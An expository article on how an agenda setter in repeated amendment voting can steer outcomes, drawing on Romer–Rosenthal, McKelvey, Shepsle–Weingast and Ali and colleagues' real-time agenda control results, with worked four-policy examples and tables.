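# Agenda-setter power in multi-round voting: how repeated amendment lets one proposer steer the outcome

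## Voting against a default, one round at a time

Agenda-setter power is the influence a person or body gains over a group's decision by choosing what the group votes on. Committee chairs, party leaders and school boards often hold it. They need a majority to approve any policy they propose, but they decide which policies come up for a vote. Political economists have tried since the 1970s to work out how much this control affects outcomes, and the answer depends a good deal on whether the group votes once or several times.

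A proposer who can make a new proposal after each vote has more chances to move the policy her way. But voters who know she will return may reject an early proposal that they would have accepted as a final one. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) proved in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* that, in a large class of decisions, the proposer ends up with exactly or almost exactly what she wants, even though voters foresee every step and she cannot commit to later proposals.

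### The amendment procedure

An odd number of voters must settle on one policy. The agenda setter, or setter, chooses what they vote on but has no vote in the basic model. There is always a default, the policy that stands if the current proposal fails. The initial default comes from law or history, such as last year's budget or no spending at all, and the setter has no control over it.

In each round, the setter proposes a policy, and the voters choose by majority between it and the current default. The winner becomes the default for the next round. Only the winner of the last round takes effect, so policies that win earlier and later lose don't affect how well anyone does. Economists call this series of votes the amendment procedure.

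The economist Duncan Black described a similar procedure in 1948 as ordinary committee practice. *Complexities of Majority Voting* (Miller, 2015) sets out his version, in which a member moves a motion, another moves an amendment, and the committee votes between them. The committee then votes between the winner and the next amendment. The US Congress instead votes on the amendments first and puts the finished bill against the status quo only at the end. Ali and colleagues fit their model to such bodies by treating each round as a separate bill, which will take effect unless a later bill replaces it in time. A budget for a given fiscal year works roughly this way. The legislature can revise it repeatedly until a deadline, so the number of rounds is finite.

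To predict the outcome, one must specify the rules and also the setter's preferences, the voters' preferences, whether voters look ahead, and who knows what (Rosenthal 1990, *The Setter Model*). In the basic case, everyone knows everyone's preferences.

### Four policies and three voters

Ali and colleagues use a small example that is worth learning, because most of the theory's main effects already appear in it. There are four policies, w, x, y and z. The setter ranks them in that order, with w the best and z the worst. The three voters rank them as follows, best first:

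- Voter 1: z, w, x, y
- Voter 2: x, y, z, w
- Voter 3: y, z, w, x

Four policies make six pairs. For each pair, the table gives the policy that each voter prefers and the one that wins.

| Pair | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w and x | w | x | w | w, 2 to 1 |
| w and y | w | y | y | y, 2 to 1 |
| w and z | z | z | z | z, 3 to 0 |
| x and y | x | x | y | x, 2 to 1 |
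| x and z | z | x | z | z, 2 to 1 |
| y and z | z | y | y | y, 2 to 1 |

The last column shows the majority relation, which is which policy wins a majority vote between each pair. It contains a loop, called a majority cycle, in which w beats x, x beats y, y beats z, and z beats w. Each voter ranks the policies consistently from best to worst, but the loop arises because different voters make up the majority at different steps. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, voters 1 and 2 prefer x to y, voters 2 and 3 prefer y to z, and all three prefer z to w.

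Voters with ordinary rankings can produce such a pattern. Miller cites a theorem David McGarvey proved in 1953 that for any pattern of pairwise wins, some group of such voters would generate it.

A Condorcet winner is a policy that beats every other in a majority vote between the two. The example has no Condorcet winner, since w loses to y and z, x loses to w and z, y loses to x, and z loses to y. Where one exists, the order of voting matters much less, because a Condorcet winner wins every vote it enters. The setter can then prevent it from winning only by keeping it off the ballot, which can be very effective when there is a single round.

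In the table, the setter's favorite policy is w and her least favorite is z, but all three voters prefer z to w. Her prospects therefore look poor if z is the initial default.

### Voters who look ahead

A voter facing a choice between two policies can treat it in two ways. Under myopic voting she picks whichever of the two she prefers and ignores later rounds. Under sophisticated voting she works out which policy would finally take effect if the proposal passed, and which if it failed, and votes for the option that leads to the better ending. (Miller's words for these are "sincere" and "strategic".)

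An episode from the US Congress, which Miller simplifies for the purpose, shows how far apart the two can be. In the 1950s Democrats proposed federal aid to the states for education. Representative Adam Clayton Powell moved an amendment that would deny the money to states with segregated schools. The House would vote first on the amendment and then on the bill, amended or not. Take three blocs, any two of which form a majority:

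| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Northern Democrats | amended bill | plain bill | no bill |
| Southern Democrats | plain bill | no bill | amended bill |
| Republicans | no bill | amended bill | plain bill |

Suppose everyone votes myopically. Northern Democrats and Republicans prefer the amended bill to the plain one, so the amendment passes. Southern Democrats and Republicans then vote the amended bill down. The result is no aid, which is what actually happened, and is the worst outcome for the Northern Democrats who helped pass the amendment.

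Sophisticated voters reason backward from the final vote. They see that the amended bill would lose that vote and the plain bill would win it, so the vote on the amendment is in effect a choice between no bill and the plain bill. Northern Democrats prefer the plain bill to nothing, so they vote against an amendment they like. Southern Democrats join them, and the plain bill becomes law. Republicans now get their last choice and cannot change this by voting differently.

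This way of reasoning is called backward induction. One solves the last round first, because there are no later rounds to consider, then replaces that round with its result and solves the one before it. The calculation also covers the setter's proposals. In the last round she will propose the policy she likes best among those that can pass, and the voters know this when they vote in the round before.

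Backward induction finds a subgame perfect equilibrium, a complete plan for every player that covers even situations that never arise. No player could gain by departing from her own plan at any point the game might reach. In such an equilibrium, the setter cannot threaten voters today with a proposal she would not want to make tomorrow, because they know she would choose something else.

Suppose the last vote is between z and w, and all three voters vote for w although they all prefer z. No voter can change a 3 to 0 result alone, so none has a reason to switch, and this absurd outcome is an equilibrium. Ali and colleagues rule this out with a standard assumption that each voter votes as if her own vote were decisive. The assumption is milder than it may sound, because when there are finitely many policies and no voter is indifferent between any two of them, the voters would reach the same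 outcomes by announcing their votes one after another in a fixed order.

This is still demanding, because people have to know one another's rankings, or at least which policy would win each later vote, and then reason backward from the last round to the first. Miller grants that such foresight becomes less plausible as the number of policies grows.

### One round: take it or leave it

With a single round, voters have no later votes to anticipate, so myopic and sophisticated voters behave alike. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyzes this case with local spending referendums in mind. A school board or public bureau proposes a budget, and residents vote yes or no. Nobody else may offer an alternative. If residents vote no, the law prescribes a fallback, such as last year's budget or zero.

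Their setter wants the largest budget she can get. They also consider a setter who prefers a particular level and would not want to exceed it, and the analysis hardly changes. In an example with this second kind of setter, the possible policies lie on a line from 0 to 100, and her ideal is 80. Three voters have ideals at 25, 50 and 75, and everyone likes a policy less the farther it lies from her own ideal.

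The voter at 50 is the median voter, and her vote decides whether a proposal passes. If the proposal is above the default, voters above the halfway point between the two are closer to the proposal and vote yes, while those below it vote no. If the median voter is above the halfway point, so is the voter at 75, and the proposal passes. If she is below it, so is the voter at 25, and the proposal fails. The same reasoning works for proposals below the default.

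So the setter needs to satisfy only the median voter. Let the default be 30. The median voter is 20 away from it, and she prefers any policy strictly between 30 and 70. The setter wants to get as near to 80 as she can, so she proposes a policy just under 70, and it passes. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes, which would make it exactly 70.)

Now let the default be 10. This is 40 away from the median voter, who would therefore accept anything up to 90. The setter proposes 80, her ideal policy, and it passes.

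If the default is 60, she can't move the policy any closer to 80. The median voter would accept only policies between 40 and 60, so 60 stays.

| Default | What the median voter prefers to it | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | between 10 and 90 | 80 |
| 30 | between 30 and 70 | just under 70 |
| 45 | between 45 and 55 | just under 55 |
| 60 | between 40 and 60 | 60 |
| 95 | between 5 and 95 | 80 |

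If the median voter's ideal is m, the setter's is s, and the default is d, with d below m and m below s, the outcome is the smaller of s and 2m − d (or just under 2m − d, if indifferent voters vote no). As d falls, 2m − d rises, and the setter gains until the outcome reaches her ideal. In Romer and Rosenthal's words, "The worse the status quo, the greater this threat". Her power depends on how bad the default is for the voter whose approval she needs. If the default is already at 50, she cannot change the outcome.

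The policy 50 is a Condorcet winner here, meaning it would beat any other point on the line in a head-to-head majority vote. Two candidates competing for votes would both have reason to promise it. Yet when the default is 10 or 30, the proposer never puts it to a vote. The median voter cannot hold out for it, because rejecting the proposal leads to the default rather than a better offer.

Letting the setter spend more without a vote can reduce the total she obtains. Suppose the default is 10, and a new law lets her spend 45 without asking anyone. Because 45 is now the fallback, the most she can get past the voters drops from 80 to just under 55, which the median voter much prefers. Romer and Rosenthal raised the same point against the "zero-base" budgeting bills then before the US Congress, which would have made federal programs justify their budgets from nothing at least every five years.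 A fallback of zero might help an agency obtain more money for a program that a majority was unwilling to lose.

Oregon school budgets offered a way to test the idea. Each year, a district had to ask its voters to approve any budget above a legal limit, which depended on its spending in 1916. Districts that spent little in 1916 still had a low fallback sixty years later. If the setter model is right, those districts should have spent more than similar districts with a high 1916 figure, whereas the figure should have made no difference if budgets simply followed the median voter's wishes.

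The median voter's approval does not always set the limit on what the proposer can pass. Suppose a highway department wants to replace an old bridge. A no vote keeps the old bridge, which differs in kind from a cheaper new one, so the default is no longer on the same line as the proposals. In a three-voter example of this kind, Romer and Rosenthal found that the voter whose approval sets the limit changes four times as the old bridge gets better.

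The policies in the four-policy example don't lie on a line, and there is no median voter, but a single round is still easy to solve. If the default is z, only y beats it, so the setter proposes y and it passes. This moves her from her worst policy to her second worst. If the default were x instead, she could get w immediately, because w beats x.

More rounds would add nothing on the line from 0 to 100, because once the policy stands just under 70, the median voter will accept no further move toward 80. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal 1979) nevertheless has a section on setters who exploit a sequence of elections, and the four-policy example suggests why a sequence might help the setter. After y has replaced z, a majority prefers x to y, and after that a majority prefers w to x, so three votes would be enough to move the policy from the setter's worst to her best.

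Sophisticated voters can foresee this path as well as the setter can. Voters 2 and 3 would gladly replace z with y if voting ended there. But if y leads to w, they are in effect voting for w, which both like less than z. Whether they should refuse depends on what the setter would propose next, which in turn depends on whether she has fixed her list of proposals in advance or can choose each one as she goes.

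## Agendas fixed in advance

A fixed agenda is a list of proposals that the setter chooses before the first vote and follows regardless of which ones pass. She can't react to the votes, but she can commit to later proposals, because voters know that each one will come up even if she would by then prefer to offer something else. Voters can also see from the list what lies ahead, so its value to her depends on whether they use that information.

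### Myopic voters

If the voters ignore it, the list y, x, w in the four-policy example moves the policy from z to w in three votes, and the setter gets her favorite although all three voters prefer z to w.

This depends on the majority cycle. McKelvey (1976) proved in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* that such cycles are close to unavoidable when policy has two or more dimensions, such as spending on schools and spending on roads. His voters, like those on the line from 0 to 100, prefer policies nearer to their ideal points. In that setting, either some policy is unbeaten, which requires the ideal points to balance exactly around it, or a chain of majority votes leads from any policy to any other, so cycles are never confined to a small region.

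A case with three voters shows how such a chain can run. Voters A, B and C have ideal points at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each 2 units from its center, and the default is the center. The mirror image of the default across side BC is as far from B and C as the default is, so a policy just short of that point is slightly closer to both, and they vote for it. The setter then repeats this step from the new policy across side AC, and so on around the triangle.

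| Vote | In favor | Distance from center | From A | From B | From C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | B and C | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | A and C | 3.5 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| 3 | A and B | 5.3 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| 4 | B and C | 6.9 | 8.7 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

In each vote, two voters gain an amount too small to show in the table, and the third loses a lot. After four votes, all three are much worse off than at the start.

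McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, dropped the assumption that voters care only about distance. He required only that preferences be continuous and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally, and he pointed out that a setter could reach even policies that everyone likes less than some alternative. Norman Schofield had published another version in 1978 for smooth (differentiable) preferences. He also gave conditions under which the policy can move along a continuous path of majority-approved changes, so that no single step has to be large. The number of dimensions matters more in that case. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, cite later work by Schofield indicating that two dimensions behave differently from three or more when the steps must be tiny.

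The setter in these theorems has several advantages, most of which McKelvey recognized. She knows every voter's preferences, and voters act on even barely noticeable differences between policies. She can also propose as many policies as she likes. Most important for what follows, voters don't look ahead.

### Sophisticated voters and covering

Suppose instead that sophisticated voters face the same list, y, x, w. In the last round, w would beat x but lose to y or z. Passing x in the second round would therefore lead to w. Since a majority prefers both y and z to w, x fails whether the default is y or z. The first round is then a choice between y and z, which y wins. The setter ends with y, which she could have had in a single round.

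She does better with a shorter list, x and then y. If x passes, it will face y in the second round and win. If x fails, y will face z and win. The first round is therefore in effect a choice between x and y, and voters 1 and 2 pass x. Voter 1 prefers z to x, but she cannot keep z, because helping to defeat x would give her y, her last choice.

Myopic voters would have rejected x, because z beats it, and then accepted y, so on this list the setter gains from the voters' foresight. She also gains from being bound to the list. If she were free to choose her next proposal after x passed, she would propose w, which would beat x. Voters who expected that would have rejected x in the first place, because a majority prefers y to w.

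Whether a longer or cleverer list could yield w depends on a relation called covering. Policy A covers policy B if A beats B and every policy that beats A also beats B. Here z covers w because z beats w, and the only policy that beats z, namely y, also beats w. But z does not cover x, because y beats z and loses to x.

Shepsle and Weingast (1981), in *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions*, studied what majorities choose when everyone votes strategically. The standard result, in the version they published in 1984, is that with a fixed agenda under the amendment procedure, the setter can obtain her favorite among the policies that the default does not cover, and nothing she likes better. In the example, that policy is x.

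The default does not cover a policy if and only if majority votes can lead from the default to that policy in at most two steps. This means the policy either beats the default directly or beats a third policy that does. If z is the default, the setter can reach y in one step and x in two, but w takes three, so z covers w.

Two steps are enough because the setter can use the device in the list x, y. Suppose she wants a target policy that beats a second policy, the threat, which in turn beats the default. She lists the target first and the threat second. If voters reject the target, the threat will replace the default, so they are choosing between the target and the threat, and the target wins. With myopic voters, she would reverse the order, using the threat as a stepping stone to the target.

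To see why no list yields w, we define the ending of each proposal in any list as the policy that would finally take effect if that proposal passed in its round. Each proposal has a single ending because the later proposals are the same whatever has happened before.

If no proposal leads to a final outcome that beats z, voters who start from z will reject every proposal that would change the outcome, and z survives. Only y beats z, so z can lose only if passing some proposal leads to y. When that proposal comes up, a majority would pass it if rejecting it led to w, because a majority prefers y to w. So w cannot be the final outcome, regardless of the number or order of proposals on the list.

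The same argument works for any policy that the default covers. The outcome can also depend on a single comparison. If a majority preferred w to y, and the other five pairs stayed as they were, w would be two steps from z, and the list w, y would produce w.

### How tight the limit is in a policy space

When policies vary continuously, Feld and colleagues use geometry to determine how much of the space the default covers. A median line has no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side. If all the median lines meet at one point, that point is unbeaten, but usually they don't. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches them all. Its center is a sort of generalized median of the voters, and its radius, r, measures how far they are from having an unbeaten policy. In the triangle example, the yolk is the circle that just fits inside the triangle, and r is 1.

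A policy always loses to one that lies more than 2r closer to the center. If a policy x lies more than 4r further from the center than the default, it therefore loses to the default. It also loses to any policy that beats the default, because such a policy lies at most 2r further out than the default and so is still more than 2r closer to the center than x. The default therefore covers x. If the default is at distance d from the center, a fixed list cannot lead sophisticated voters to a policy further than d + 4r from the center.

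This bound goes back to McKelvey's *Covering, dominance, and institution-free properties of social change* (1986). In the triangle, where the default is the center, the limit is 4 units. The policy after the second vote, 3.5 units out, is two steps from the default, so the setter can still reach it. The setter cannot reach the policies after the third and fourth votes.

The result limits how far outcomes can be from the center, although writers sometimes describe it as keeping them near the default. The setter can obtain any policy closer to the center than the default is, in at most two rounds, whether or not voters look ahead. So if the default is far out on one side, she can obtain a policy nearly as far out on the opposite side.

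On the line from 0 to 100, the yolk is a single point, the median voter's ideal point of 50, so its radius r is 0. No list can therefore move the policy further from 50 than the default is, and extra rounds give the proposer no more power.

Researchers disagree about how severe this constraint is in practice. Shepsle and Weingast thought it was loose because the setter in their examples could typically get an outcome at or near her ideal. Feld and colleagues object that those examples have only three voters. With more voters, they expect the yolk to be small compared with the spread of ideal points, which would make the bound fairly tight. Their view seems more plausible for a large legislature, but it rests on an expectation about how ideal points are spread and wouldn't hold for every voting body.

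The yolk also limits a setter whose voters are myopic. Each vote can take the policy at most 2r further out, so if r is 0.1, moving it 10 units outward takes at least 50 votes. To approach 2r per vote, the proposals have to swing back and forth across the space by larger and larger amounts, as they do in the triangle. Feld and colleagues calculate the effect of a custom against big jumps. If r is 1 and no step can be longer than 6 units, a policy already 10 units out can move less than 0.6 units further in one vote, and a policy 30 units out can move only about 0.2. McKelvey's chains exist, but many of them would take too many votes for a committee chair to use.

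The policies that no other policy covers also include the outcomes of competition between two candidates in a large electorate and of cooperative bargaining in small committees. McKelvey concluded in 1986 that majority rule might therefore produce similar results under quite different institutions. This conclusion is in tension with the idea of a powerful setter, and it depends on which agendas she may use.

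### Other kinds of agenda

The two-step limit comes from the amendment procedure. To get w, the setter needs voters to expect that rejecting it will lead to x. That threat is believable only if y comes later on the list, because otherwise z would survive. But under the amendment procedure, a proposal that passes must still face every later one, so w would have to face the same y that makes the threat believable, and y beats it.

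Feld and colleagues let the setter choose which policies to list. Banks (1985), in *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control*, found the exact conditions under which a policy can win when the agenda must include every available policy and the setter chooses only their order. The winner must head a chain of policies in which each member beats all those below it, and no policy outside the chain may beat every member. These conditions can exclude policies that no other policy covers. In the four-policy example, they exclude only w, which z covers. The policy x, for instance, can win because it heads a chain with y, and neither w nor z beats both.

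Many parliaments instead use the successive procedure, in which members vote on proposals one at a time until one wins a majority and takes effect. This is essentially the closed rule. Yang (2025), in *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners*, lists Germany, Denmark, Hungary and the Czech Republic among the countries that use the successive procedure, and the United States, the United Kingdom, Finland and Switzerland among those that use the amendment procedure.

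Suppose the setter has a closed rule and the list w, x, y, with z as the default. If the first two proposals fail, y beats z. In the second round voters therefore choose between x and y, and x wins. In the first round they choose between w and x, and w wins with the votes of voters 1 and 3. The process then ends with w, even though everyone prefers z to it. Under the amendment procedure the same list yields x, because x passes in the second round whether or not w passed in the first.

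The method works for any chain of majority-approved steps. The setter lists the policies from the end of the chain back to the start. Each proposal passes if it comes up, because rejecting it leads to the policy before it in the chain, which a majority likes less. Under the closed rule, she can therefore use a fixed list to get any policy she can reach from the default by a chain of any length. Ali and colleagues trace this result to Miller's *Graph-Theoretical Approaches to the Theory of Voting* (1977).

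The closed rule also removes a protection that myopic voters have under the amendment procedure. A myopic voter there supports a proposal only if she likes it better than everything still to come, so a majority can reject a Condorcet winner in the hope of something else. Yang gives an example with three voters whose rankings, best first, are:

- a, b, c, d
- d, a, b, c
- b, c, a, d

Policy a beats each of the others, but if it comes up first, it fails because only the first voter prefers it to all the rest, and then b passes. Sophisticated voters would work out that rejecting a leads to b, so they would accept a.

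Miller's theory covers binary voting trees, which are agendas of yes-or-no votes where each result determines the next question and each path ends at a policy. For a given set of policies at the ends of the paths, some tree leads sophisticated voters to a particular policy exactly when a chain of majority votes leads to it from every other policy in the set. All four policies in the example, including w, meet this condition. According to *Agenda-manipulation in ranking* (Curello and Sinander, 2020), Miller determined which policies a setter can obtain with successive and arbitrary agendas, for both sophisticated and myopic voters, and with amendment agendas for myopic voters, while Banks did so for amendment agendas with sophisticated voters.

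Ordeshook and Schwartz (1987), in *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, argued that the amendment procedure is often not the right model of a legislature such as the US Congress, because many agendas in Congress and its committees have a different form. Earlier work had concluded that strategic voting greatly weakens the setter, but it had considered only amendment agendas. Ordeshook and Schwartz gave counterexamples in which the earlier results fail once the setter may use any form of agenda that common parliamentary practice allows. The setter then has more influence, even when everyone votes strategically. They also proved theorems about the limits that remain on that influence.

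This is a strong objection to treating the two-step limit as a general consequence of foresight. The voters in the closed-rule example are as sophisticated as those in the amendment example, yet they still end up with w. But the setter can exploit the difference between the two procedures only if she may choose the agenda's form as well as its contents. Where standing rules require the amendment procedure, the limit on fixed lists holds.

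### Committing to a complete plan

Even under the amendment procedure, a setter could escape the two-step limit if she could commit to a complete plan, with a proposal for every situation that might arise, rather than just a fixed list. She could then imitate the closed rule by announcing that she will propose w first, x if w fails, and y if x fails too, and that once anything has passed she will leave it alone for the remaining rounds. Voters would face the same choices as under the closed rule, and w would pass in the first round. A fixed list could not contain this plan, because what she does in the second round depends on the result of the first.

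Ali and colleagues use such a setter as their benchmark for the power of commitment. With enough rounds, she obtains her favorite among the policies reachable from the default by a chain of majority-approved steps.

She cannot go beyond the reachable policies. If voters rejected every proposal, the default would stand. Now work back from there one round at a time. Each vote either keeps the outcome that would follow a rejection or exchanges it for one that a majority prefers. A chain of majority-approved steps therefore connects the default to the final outcome, and it has no more steps than there are rounds. That is why the setter needs at least three rounds to get from z to w. (The argument covers plans that respond only to which proposals have passed. Ali and colleagues conjecture that responding to individual votes would not help her either.)

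McKelvey's theorems show that in a policy space of two or more dimensions, nearly every policy is reachable from nearly every other. Combined with the benchmark, this implies that a setter who could commit to a complete plan and had enough rounds would almost always obtain her ideal policy from sophisticated voters, just as she would from myopic ones.

However, her plan for the four policies includes a promise she would want to break. If voters rejected w and then accepted x, she would have to stop there, even though a majority would accept w if she proposed it again in the last round.

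## Proposals chosen as the voting unfolds

In many committees and legislatures, the chair doesn't have to follow a fixed plan. She decides what to put to a vote after seeing what has passed, and she can bring back a proposal that lost or amend one that won. Ali and colleagues call this real-time agenda control. It gives the chair more flexibility than a fixed list would, but she can't commit to what she will propose later, and it is hard to guess which matters more.

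Their basic game has finitely many policies and a known number of rounds, and no player is indifferent between any two policies. In every round the setter may propose any policy, including the current default if she wants to keep it.

### Solving the four-policy game

The last round is a take-it-or-leave-it vote. The setter looks at the default and at the policies a majority prefers to it, and picks the one she likes best. This is her favorite improvement on the default, and φ(p) stands for her favorite improvement on a policy p. In the four-policy example, she ranks the policies w, x, y, z from best to worst, so:

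- φ(z) = y, because only y beats z.
- φ(y) = x, because only x beats y.
- φ(x) = w, because w and z both beat x, and she prefers w.
- φ(w) = w, because y and z beat w, but she likes both of them less.

With one round and z as the default, she therefore gets y.

Now suppose there are two rounds. In the first, voters consider which final policy each result would lead to. If they reject the proposal, z remains and the final policy is y. If they pass w or x, the final policy is w, and if they pass y, it is x. A majority prefers y to w, so a proposal of w or x fails. A majority also prefers x to y, so a proposal of y passes. The setter therefore proposes y in the first round and x in the second, and the final policy is x.

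With three rounds, if voters reject the first proposal, y, then z stays in place with two rounds to go, and the final outcome is x. If they pass y, the setter can propose x in the second round. If that proposal passes, w would replace x in the last round, whereas if it fails, x would replace y. A majority prefers w to x, so the second proposal passes and the final outcome is w. The first vote is therefore also a choice between w and x, and y passes.

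The table gives the final policy for every default and number of rounds.

| Default | One round left | Two rounds left | Three rounds left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w | w | w | w |
| x | w | w | w |
| y | x | w | w |
| z | y | x | w |

So the setter gets from her worst policy to her best in three rounds. The next table lists the three votes on the path from z to w. Its last column shows who would support each proposal if everyone voted myopically.

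| Round | Proposal and default | Final policy if it passes | Final policy if it fails | Votes in favor | Myopic votes in favor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | y against z | w | x | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| 2 | x against y | w | x | 1 and 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | w against x | w | x | 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 |

Voters 1 and 3 pass all three proposals because both prefer w to x. To do so, voter 1 has to support her least favorite policy, y, against her favorite, z, in the first round, and voter 3 has to support her least favorite, x, against her favorite, y, in the second. Voter 2 opposes x in the second round, although it is her first choice, because she can see that w will replace it.

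### Why foresight does not save the default

All three voters prefer z to w. They can see from the start that the process will end at w, and any two of them could prevent this by voting no three times. But they never get to vote on w against z. A rejection leaves the default unchanged and uses up one of the setter's rounds. She gets w with three rounds and x with two, so the first vote is in effect a choice between w and x, and voters 1 and 3 prefer w.

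To keep z, the voters would have to reject every proposal, and they can't count on one another to do it. Suppose all three agree to try. If z is still the default in the last round, the setter will propose y, and voters 2 and 3 will break the agreement because they prefer y to z. Voters 1 and 2 can foresee this, so they would break the agreement a round earlier, when passing y leads to x, which they prefer to y. Voters 1 and 3 can foresee that too, so they break it in the first round to get w instead of x.

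A smaller agreement has the same problem. Voters 2 and 3 both prefer y to w, so they would gain by rejecting everything until the last round and then accepting y. But in the second round voter 2 could get x, which she likes even better, by joining voter 1, so voter 3 can't rely on her. A bloc that could bind its members would protect voters 2 and 3 in this case. Ali and colleagues leave open how much such blocs would weaken a setter in general.

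The proposals y, x and w succeed here but give the setter only y on a fixed list, because rejecting x in the second round has different consequences. On the fixed list, only w is still to come, and w loses to y, so voters can keep y by rejecting x. A setter with real-time control would respond to the defeat by proposing x again, and it would pass this time because no round would remain in which she could replace it with w. Voters therefore cannot keep y and must choose between w and x.

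The setter thus gets w whether all the voters are myopic or all are sophisticated. Ali and colleagues suspect that whether this also holds for voters with partial foresight depends on the kind of foresight and on whether voters differ in it. The example shows that such differences can matter. Suppose only voter 1 is myopic, and everyone else knows it. Her first choice is z, so she votes against every proposal while z is the default, and the setter needs the votes of both other voters. Voter 3 knows that if z lasts until the final round, y will replace it. Since y is her first choice, she rejects every earlier proposal. The setter ends with y, which she ranks two places below w. Voter 1 also ends with y, her last choice, although foresight would have given her w, her second.

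### The general rule

In the example, each extra round applies φ once more. From z, one round gives φ(z) = y, two give φ(φ(z)) = x, and three give φ(φ(φ(z))) = w. The notation φᵗ(p) means φ applied t times to p. Ali and colleagues prove in Lemma 1 that with T rounds and an initial default x₀, every equilibrium ends with φᵀ(x₀). The proof is a short induction on the number of rounds.

With one round, a proposal replaces the default if and only if a majority prefers it, so the setter gets φ(x₀).

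Suppose the claim holds for T − 1 rounds from any default, and consider the first of T rounds. If the proposal fails, x₀ remains the default with T − 1 rounds left, and the final policy is r = φᵀ⁻¹(x₀). If a proposal a passes, the final policy is φᵀ⁻¹(a). Voters compare these two final policies, so the proposal can change the outcome only if a majority prefers φᵀ⁻¹(a) to r. The final policy must therefore be either r or a policy that beats r. The best such policy for the setter is φ(r), by the definition of φ.

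We still have to check that she can get φ(r). Proposing it now doesn't always work, because she might want to amend it later and voters would know this. But she can propose φ(x₀). If this passes, the remaining T − 1 rounds each apply φ once more, so the final policy is φᵀ(x₀). This equals φ(r), because r is φᵀ⁻¹(x₀). If φ(r) differs from r, a majority prefers it to r, so the proposal passes. If φ(r) equals r, she can't improve on r, and the final policy is r whatever she proposes. In both cases the final policy is φᵀ(x₀), which completes the induction.

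The proof also gives the setter a simple strategy, which Ali and colleagues call greedy. In every round, she proposes her favorite improvement on the current default, as if that round were the last. Against sophisticated voters, no other strategy does better for her, including giving something up early to gain more later.

If she plays this way and the voters pass her proposals, every vote has the same two possible final outcomes. Passing the proposal leads to φᵀ(x₀), and rejecting it leads to φᵀ⁻¹(x₀), because she always loses exactly one round when a proposal is rejected. The same majority therefore supports her throughout. A new majority would have to form at each step only if the voters were myopic.

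In slides on the result, Ali and colleagues describe each additional round as removing policies that could otherwise have been the final outcome. In the table of outcomes, the final policy can be w, x or y, but not z, when one round is left. With two rounds left, it can be only w or x, and with three, only w.

The proof uses majority rule only to determine which policies can replace which. If a proposal needed two-thirds of the votes, φ(p) would be the setter's favorite among p and the policies that two-thirds of the voters prefer to p, and the same induction would work.

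### When she gets her favorite from any default

A policy is unimprovable if there is no other policy that both the setter and a majority prefer to it. Applying φ leaves an unimprovable policy unchanged and replaces any other policy with one the setter ranks higher. Repeated application therefore never cycles, even when the majority relation does, and it stops only at an unimprovable policy. With |X| policies, the setter can move up her ranking at most |X| − 1 times, so after |X| − 1 rounds the final policy is always unimprovable.

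The setter's favorite policy is always unimprovable because she prefers no other policy to it. A choice problem is manipulable if, for every other policy, there is an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. Ali and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that in a game with at least |X| − 1 rounds, the setter gets her favorite policy in every equilibrium, from every initial default, if and only if the problem is manipulable.

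If the problem is manipulable, the agenda setter can keep moving to policies she prefers until she reaches her favorite, which takes at most |X| − 1 rounds. If it isn't manipulable, some policy other than her favorite is unimprovable. When that policy is the initial default, it stays in place no matter how many rounds she has. She may still get her favorite from other defaults.

The four-policy problem is manipulable because the agenda setter and a majority agree on replacing z with y, y with x, and x with w. With four policies, the theorem guarantees that she gets w within three rounds. She needs all three rounds if voting starts at z, two if it starts at y, and one if it starts at x.

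Manipulability depends on what the setter wants as well as on the voters' preferences, whereas the endless majority cycles in McKelvey's theorems depend only on the voters. It requires that for every policy except the setter's favorite, there is another that she and a majority both prefer, while McKelvey's chains may pass through policies she detests. A problem with no cycle can be manipulable, but only if the Condorcet winner is her favorite. If the Condorcet winner is any other policy, she can never replace it once it is the default. Cycles help her because they leave fewer policies that no majority wants to replace.

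The theorem requires more rounds as the number of policies grows, so its guarantee is weak for a budget that could be any whole number of dollars. Ali and colleagues also prove an approximate version for such cases. In a manipulable problem, whenever the setter is more than a given amount short of her best possible result, some available policy would make her and a majority better off by at least a fixed amount. Gains of that size can be repeated only a limited number of times before she is close to her maximum. The number of rounds she needs depends on how close she wants to get, but not on how finely one divides the policies, provided the division is fine enough.

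### Gradual and sudden change

The final policy is the same in every equilibrium, but the sequence of proposals leading to it can vary. In the three-round game from z, the setter could propose w immediately. If w passes, it will be the final policy, because she won't try to replace it in the remaining rounds. If it fails, the final policy will be x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they pass it. The group thus replaces z, in a single vote, with a policy that all three voters like less. Someone reading the record of that vote would wrongly conclude that two of the three prefer w to z.

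She can jump to the final policy like this only if it is unimprovable. With two rounds, the final policy is x, which she and a majority would both replace with w. Without a fixed list to bind her, she can't pass x in the first round, so she has to pass y first and propose x in the last round, after which she can no longer amend it.

If the proposer has four or more rounds, the first few votes may not affect the final outcome. Three rounds are enough for her to move the outcome from z to w, so with four she can get w even if her first proposal fails. Voters then have no reason to vote one way or the other, and some early proposals may lose. The theory therefore predicts the final outcome better than it predicts how many proposals pass along the way.

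### A policy she cannot keep off the ballot

Ali and colleagues give a second example with the same four policies and the same ranking for the setter, but with a different majority relation. Now x beats w and z, w beats y, and y beats z. The other two results can stay as they were, with x beating y and z beating w. These three rankings, best first, would produce this pattern:

- Voter 1: x, w, y, z
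- Voter 2: x, y, z, w
- Voter 3: x, z, w, y

Every voter's first choice is x. The setter prefers only w to x, and w loses to x, so x is unimprovable and the problem is not manipulable.

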